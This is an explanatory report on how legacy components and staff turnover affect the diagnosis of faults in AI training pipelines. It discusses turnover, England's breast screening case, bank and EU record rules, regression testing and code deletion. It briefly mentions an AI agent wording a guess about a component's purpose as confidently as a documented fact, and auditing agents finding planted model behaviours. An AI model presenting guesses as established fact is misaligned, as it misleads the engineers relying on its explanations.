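No published account traces any of the AI incidents described so far to an employee's departure. A simple calculation suggests why departures may not have mattered much yet. If a company loses a fraction r of its staff each year, and everyone is equally likely to leave, the chance that a component's author is still there after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. The table applies this formula to some of the periods in the incident reports, using three example rates that are not estimates for any company.

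| Time since somebody wrote the component | 10% leave each year | 20% leave each year | 40% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (about as long as the goblins took to spread) | 95% | 89% | 77% |
| 8 months (Anthropic's workaround) | 93% | 86% | 71% |
| 21 months (Facebook's ranking fault) | 83% | 68% | 41% |
| 9 years (Knight Capital's old code) | 39% | 13% | 1% |

Even at a company that loses 40% of its staff each year, the person who wrote a workaround eight months ago would probably still be there to explain it. After nine years, that person would probably have left even if turnover were low. If AI laboratories keep their training pipelines for that long, they will have many more components whose authors have left.

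The formula assumes that people leave one at a time and independently. But a whole team may leave together to start a company, including everyone who could have explained a component. Nassif and Robillard's results show how uneven such losses can be. A laboratory's overall turnover rate would hide this, because it counts the departure of a recruiter the same as that of the only engineer who understood an old reward rule. A rate published by the company itself may also understate turnover, for example by leaving out people on short contracts.

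Employees who stay at a company may still not be consulted. Investigators can misunderstand an old system while people who understand it are still available, as happened in England's breast screening programme.

### A misdiagnosis in England's breast screening programme

On 2 May 2018, the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that an IT failure might have prevented up to 450,000 women from receiving their final invitation to breast screening. Officials had advised him that a computer algorithm was to blame. The system did not use machine learning. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that it had broadly worked as its designers intended, and that the main error was in a document.

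The programme had invited women every three years since the late 1980s, and most screening units selected them by year of birth. A woman's last invitation came in the year she turned 68, 69 or 70, depending on when it was her area's turn. In November 2013, a new specification said that women should receive invitations "until they reach the age of 71". The two rules can give different results. A woman born in August 1946 might have been screened in March 2014, when she was 67, and her area's next turn would have been in March 2017, when she was 70. Under the specification, she should have received another invitation, but the software would not have sent one because she would turn 71 later that year.

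The review concluded that the sentence in the specification was a mistake and that nobody had meant to change the policy. It found no complete record of why the sentence was added, and none of the three responsible organisations could explain how the document was approved. Nobody adapted the software to the new wording or told the screening units to change what they did.

The Department of Health, NHS England and the newly created Public Health England had shared responsibility for the breast screening programme only since a reorganisation in April 2013. The review found no evidence that, at the time of this handover, they had a shared understanding of how the programme worked. Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) similarly reported that few people in senior roles fully understood how it worked in detail.

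In January 2018, Public Health England noticed that some women near the upper age limit were not receiving screening invitations. It suspected an algorithm that the programme had added in 2009 for AgeX, an Oxford-led trial that offered screening to some women slightly below or above the usual ages. The suspicion was reasonable because the algorithm had wrongly excluded a small number of 69-year-olds. But most of the women counted as having missed an invitation only under the 2013 specification.

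Several people could have corrected the mistake. In March 2017, a screening unit had noticed that the software used only the year of birth and asked Hitachi, which maintained it, to change it. Hitachi replied that the software was following the programme's original rule. The AgeX researchers later told Public Health England that their trial's algorithm was consistent with that rule, and one of the agency's own quality assurance specialists explained that using birth years was an old decision. According to the Independent Breast Screening Review, Public Health England did not fully consider this advice or consult key people who knew the programme's history.

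As officials analysed more data, they reduced their estimate of the number of affected women from 450,000 to 195,565 and then to about 122,000. The review found that over nine years only about 5,000 women had not received an invitation when they should have. It attributed these cases mostly to manual errors in using two complicated computer systems and to delays at screening units. Thousands of other women had received unnecessary warnings.

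Public Health England's report still describes the incident as a failure to offer more than 120,000 women their final screening. It judges the programme by the 2013 specification, while the review judged it mainly by what the government had intended. The review considered it debatable whether the specification had accidentally changed the policy. In the review's opinion, if the specification had neither changed the policy nor given women reason to expect another invitation, there had been no incident. Both reports agree that the AgeX trial was not the main cause, as does the University of Oxford, which has an interest in defending its trial. The university adds that invitations have been based on women's actual birthdays since September 2018.

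In this case, the investigators relied on a written rule that was wrong, although some of the necessary knowledge was still available. The case therefore does not show that staff departures caused the misdiagnosis. A wrong record can be more harmful than a missing one, because people who think they have the answer are less likely to ask a colleague. The same could happen at an AI company if staff compared a model with an outdated specification and "repaired" behaviour that the developers had intended.

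### Code written by AI

When a program's author is an AI model, there may be nobody to consult even on the day the code goes into use. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company counted this itself and sells Claude as a programming tool, so it has an interest in a high figure. The figure also doesn't measure who made the decisions, since an engineer may have chosen the design and the size of every penalty before asking Claude to write the code.

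*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-generated code affects measures like the truck factor. In the tax firm's five files, Ben needed nine changes to become a second author of the serving code, which raised the truck factor from 1 to 2. If an AI agent wrote those nine changes in an afternoon and Ben approved them under his own name, the archive could look the same. The firm would seem to depend less on Ana, although Ben might not be able to explain any of the changes.

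He might also understand the changes very well. A careful reviewer has to work out what each change does and whether it is right, and can learn almost as much from that as from writing it. The archive doesn't show how carefully he read. If understanding is the main product of programming, as Naur thought, a company that merges AI-written code without studying it never gains that understanding, so it has none to lose when the person who approved the code leaves.

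AI agents may also make lost knowledge less of a problem. An agent can read an entire codebase and its history much faster than a new employee, and it can answer the same question many times. There is evidence that agents can help find the cause of strange behaviour. Codex helped OpenAI's staff trace the goblins to a reward, and the agent in *AuditBench* often identified planted behaviours without developers' notes.

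Neither agent had to find out why a component existed, which is harder than finding out what it does. In the tax firm's case, an agent could quickly find that answers over 300 words lose points and measure what happens without the penalty. But the firm might have added the penalty because of its phone app, because long answers cost more to produce, or because customers had complained about them. The code would be the same in all three cases. The penalty is now pointless if the firm added it for the app, but perhaps not if the firm added it to reduce costs.

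If the agent found a message from 2024 about replies being cut off in the app, it could give the real reason and show its evidence. Without one, it could only guess, and a language model's guess can be worded as confidently as a documented fact. A company could test how reliable its agents are by hiding the comments and messages about some recent components, asking an agent why each one exists, and comparing its answers with those of the people who built the components. It would have to run this test before those people left.

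## Remedies: records, repeated tests and removal of old parts

The tax firm had several chances to prevent its customers' complaints. The engineer could have recorded why she added the 300-word penalty. Her colleagues could have tested each new model on questions that need long answers, or the firm could have given every temporary line an expiry date. Companies use versions of all three remedies, but developed most of them for ordinary software or simpler statistical models. Researchers have tested only some of them on the behaviour of AI systems.

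### Inventories, lineage records and decision logs

A model inventory lists the models an organisation uses, with the purpose of each and the person responsible for it. If it also lists the programs that use each model's output, a team planning a change can warn the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues described. The inventory would probably not have included the tax firm's penalty, though, because the penalty was a line of reward code and not a model.

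A lineage record shows how one model came from others. It lists the starting weights, datasets, reward code and graders for each training run, and the source model for each machine-written example. The tax firm could use such a record to find every model trained on answers shaped by the penalty, and would see that deleting the line was not enough.

Companies can identify each file in the record by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, so companies could use the hash to find a renamed copy of a withdrawn dataset, but not a cropped or filtered copy, because any change to the contents changes the hash.

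A decision log records why people made their choices. A useful entry also gives the alternatives that the team rejected and the circumstances in which someone should reconsider. The engineer might have written that she had decided against repairing the old phone app because a new one was due. Her colleague could not have learned this from the code.

### What bank supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors have set out in detail which records they expect banks to keep on the statistical models they use to approve loans and estimate losses. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The OCC (2011) told banks to document each model so that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", as well as its limitations and key assumptions. Those parties include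 an engineer who takes over a model after its developer has left.

The guidance also called for an inventory of models that were in use, under development or recently retired. An entry was to cover:

- the model's purpose and any restrictions on its use
- its inputs, their sources and any other models it relied on
- the date of its last update
- the people responsible for developing and validating it
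- how long the bank expected it to remain valid

The last item works like an expiry date. Banks were also to list significant variants of a model separately and cross-reference them, which gives a simple lineage record. Internal auditors were to check that the inventory was complete.

The OCC foresaw that developers who know a model well may not appreciate the value of documenting it, and told banks to give them incentives to do so. This probably wasn't enough, since the consultancy PwC found that financial firms tended to invest too little in complete and up-to-date documentation despite regulators' emphasis on it. PwC has an interest in finding shortcomings because it advises firms on such matters, but underinvestment is to be expected when the people who write the documents are not the ones who will need them.

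On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is much less specific about records. It doesn't list what an inventory should contain or say that documentation should be understandable to outsiders. In 2011 the agencies wrote that managing model risk without adequate documentation "will be ineffective", but now they write that documentation "helps to support" it. They still recommend documenting a model's main design choices and assumptions as part of validation. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

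The new guidance does not cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. It also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank ran the tax firm's assistant, the guidance would not cover the assistant, or the 300-word penalty if the bank used that rule by itself. The Federal Reserve lets each bank decide which controls suit such tools.

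The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice accompanying the guidance, that supervisors planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. On 4 November 2026, it issued a separate framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic systems. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, examiners may consider where a system came from, whether its use has gradually widened, and whether a vendor has changed the model. In the framework, the OCC also warns that a vendor's product may contain a model from another company that has no contract with the bank.

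The framework creates no new requirements, but the article advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including a record of changes to the system. This record would help an engineer more than a general description of the model, because it could show which change came just before a fault.

### Record duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some records a legal duty. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates:

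| What the company provides | Main record duties | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model, which others can use for many tasks | Technical documentation and a public summary of training content | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| A high-risk system for a listed use, such as recruitment or credit assessment | Technical documentation, logs, retention of documents and monitoring after release | 2 December 2027 |
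| A high-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift | The same as for listed uses | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to state the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones. The documentation must also explain the main design choices and the reasons for them, so a provider that complied fully would have something close to a decision log.

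Providers must keep this documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* gives the same two starting dates for that duty. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* adds that they must also keep documents about their quality management and about changes approved by the outside bodies that assess some products. Providers keep these records for national authorities, so a customer with a misbehaving system has no right to see them under this article.

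Providers can delete the system's automatic logs much sooner, after a minimum of six months according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Facebook's ranking fault had no noticeable effect for at least 21 months. A provider that deleted its logs after six months would have none showing how such a system behaved when the fault first appeared, though the documents kept for ten years would still show what the provider had intended.

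Post-market monitoring means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, which could reveal both behavioural drift and data drift. This duty is in a different chapter of the Act from the documentation rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems start on the postponed dates, so in practice the monitoring duty does too. The amendments also removed the requirement to use a European Commission template for monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They extended simplified documentation to companies that have fewer than 750 employees and meet a financial limit.

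Many of the oldest systems may be exempt from these duties. According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A provider that leaves an old system's design largely unchanged therefore does not have to document it, even if nobody remembers how it works. The exemption also gives the provider a reason to avoid major changes.

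Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested a model and show regulators the documentation on request. Tax advice is not among the main high-risk uses. If the tax firm had built its assistant on another company's model, that company would have to document the model but would know nothing about the firm's penalty.

### Whether records help people find a cause

A regulator can check whether a company has a document, but this doesn't show whether an engineer could use it to find a fault. The best evidence that documents help comes from ordinary software. Arisholm, Briand and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of UML Documentation on Software Maintenance*, had students change programs with or without design diagrams. On complex tasks, students with diagrams made more correct changes once they had learned to use them. The diagrams did not save time overall, and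 on simple tasks, the time spent updating them could outweigh the benefit.

For AI systems, OpenAI's scan of past training runs shows that old records can reveal a fault nobody had noticed, but not how much longer the search would have taken without them. A company could measure this by applying the 2011 standard literally. It could give a component's documents to an engineer who has never seen the component, ask what removing it would do, and then remove it from a test copy to check the answer.

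Records can also become outdated. If someone changes the code but not the document, the next reader will have a precise description of a system that no longer exists. England's breast screening investigators trusted a written specification that some of their colleagues knew was wrong. An automatic record of which datasets went into a training run is less likely to become outdated than a written explanation, but it doesn't include the reasons for choosing them.

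Keeping records accurate takes time. If a company has 2,000 datasets, flags and reward rules, and checking each one's record takes 20 minutes a year, the checks take about 667 hours a year. That is several months of one person's work, not counting the time to write new records. It would make sense to start with the parts that affect the most users or whose authors have left.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that such rules have been a heavier burden than expected, and attributes this to delays in technical standards and national oversight. In September 2026, US bank supervisors proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers. According to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), they believed its detailed examples had become "de facto checklists". That guidance was not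 about model records, but staff could treat those the same way, filling in every field without asking whether a stranger would understand the result.

### Counting the answers an update gets wrong

A regression is a fault that an update introduces, and a regression suite is a set of tests that developers repeat on every release to catch such faults. Ordinary software should pass every test, but an AI model usually gets some answers wrong in every release. Developers therefore often compare total scores, which can hide many changes in individual answers.

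Suppose the tax firm's old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 820. The new model might have fixed 70 of the old model's errors and made 50 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), a paper on image classifiers, calls each new error of this kind a "negative flip". The negative flip rate here is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If most of those 50 questions were about farming, the new model would be worse for farmers even though its total score had improved.

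Comparing individual answers also makes the test more sensitive. The formula used earlier for two separate samples gives a standard score of only 1.14 for the rise from 800 to 820. For two models that answered the same questions, developers can use the numbers of gains and losses:

z = (70 − 50) / √(70 + 50) ≈ 1.83

This is still below the usual threshold of 1.96, but much closer. The firm can get this result without extra questions if it has kept the old model's individual answers.

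Some flips happen by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the old model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, two runs of it will produce about 25 negative flips (100 × ½ × ½), where the first answer is right and the second is wrong. Developers should therefore run the old model twice, count the negative flips between the runs, and check whether the new model produces more.

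Developers can also train a model to avoid negative flips. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) used the old model as a reference when they trained its successor, and reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. But a new model trained to match the old one may also reproduce its faults, in which case the remedy adds to the problem of inheritance.

Similarly, the 2011 bank guidance recommended that banks test the forecasts of both the old model and the adjusted version against actual outcomes before replacing one with the other. To catch slow drift, a bank should also test against a fixed baseline.

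A regression suite can preserve part of what a departing engineer knows. If she adds a question that once exposed a fault, the test will catch that fault when it recurs, even if nobody remembers the first occurrence. But tests can become legacy components too. If a test from 2024 required every answer to be under 300 words, the tax firm's repaired model would fail it, and somebody might restore the penalty to make the test pass. The reason for each test therefore needs to be recorded, just as it does for the code.

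### Testing the live system

Tests on a development copy miss faults in the serving code that customers' requests pass through. To catch these, a company can send a fixed set of questions through the live system every hour and compare the answers with earlier ones. Outside researchers have detected changes in commercial models this way, though they seldom found the causes. The company can look for the cause by checking when the answers changed against its release records.

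Frequent tests also produce frequent false alarms. If a company tests every hour and investigates each score above 1.96 or below −1.96, it should expect this many a year from a system that never changes:

24 × 365 × 5% = 438

Staff who receive more than one false alarm a day will probably start to ignore the alarms, as Knight Capital's staff ignored the company's automatic e-mails. Teams can reduce the number of false alarms by repeating the test after an alarm and calling an engineer only if the result persists.

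A company can also release an update to a small, randomly chosen group of users first, then compare the old and new versions on the same day and on the same kinds of question. Any difference between them is then unlikely to come from data drift. This works well for sudden faults but poorly for slow drift, unless the company also keeps sending a few users' requests to a much older version.

### Expiry dates and automatic deletion

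Besides recording and testing old parts, a company can remove them. When a developer adds a feature flag, she can give it an expiry date. After that date, an automatic test fails until somebody removes the flag or extends the date. The team then has to decide whether to keep the flag, and its author is probably still at the company. Chromium's developers, for example, must name an owner and an expiry version for the experimental flags that users can switch on in the browser.

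An expiry date works only if people do not extend it automatically. Deleting a flag also takes some effort, because the code it controls may be spread over many files. *Piranha* (Ramanathan, Clapp and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that automates most of this work. A developer at Uber gives the tool an old flag's name and its final setting, on or off. If the setting is on, the tool deletes the code for "off", removes the check that chose between the two settings, and looks for other code that this has made unnecessary. It then sends the proposed change to the flag's author for approval.

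Between December 2017 and May 2019, Piranha proposed deletions for 1,381 flags, about 17% of the total. Over 85% of its proposals passed Uber's automatic tests, and developers accepted 65% unchanged. The rest show why Uber wanted a person to check each proposal. The workflow is less useful if a flag's author has left, because someone who may never have heard of the flag then has to judge it.

Meta's system goes further and can delete code and data without a person's approval. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (Shackleton, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system deleted more than 104 million lines of code and 12.8 million data assets, such as database tables. These figures don't measure how many faults the deletions prevented, and most of the deleted code might never have caused any trouble.

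Automatic deletion is best suited to dead code. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years before it caused the firm's losses, so a tool like Meta's would have had plenty of time to remove it. But the tax firm's penalty ran every time the firm trained a model, so a tool that looks for unused code would not have removed it.

Such a tool can also mistake rarely used code for dead code. If a function runs only on the annual deadline for tax returns, a tool that checks the last 90 days of use will miss it about three times in four. Sculley and colleagues' example of the old product numbers shows a similar danger with data. The code looked like a leftover, but a model still depended on it.

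Even a part that should be removed may be hiding another fault, as Anthropic found when it removed its workaround. A cautious team can first turn the part off for a small share of requests, keep the code in place so that the part is easy to turn back on, and delete it only after a full cycle of normal use. This takes time and leaves the old code in the system for longer. It is probably worth doing for a safety filter or a reward rule, but not for a flag that once changed the colour of a button.

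### Which remedies have been tested on AI behaviour

Uber and Meta deleted code that programmers had written rather than habits that a model had learned. Developers who delete an old reward rule have to retrain the model to find out what changes without it, so counts of deleted code provide little evidence about this kind of legacy component. The evidence for tests is much more directly about AI behaviour. The evidence for records is less direct than the evidence for tests but more direct than the evidence for deletion.

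| Remedy | Evidence from AI behaviour | Evidence from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories and decision logs | No direct test of whether they speed up diagnosis | Students with design diagrams made more correct changes to complex programs |
| Records of training runs | OpenAI found an unnoticed fault in old runs, without a comparison group | Not applicable |
| Regression suites | Researchers have counted and reduced negative flips in image and language models | Standard practice |
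| Tests on live systems | Outside monitoring has detected changes in commercial models, but seldom their causes | Standard practice |
| Flag expiry and automatic deletion | No test on habits that a model has learned | Uber and Meta have published how much they removed, but not how many faults they avoided |
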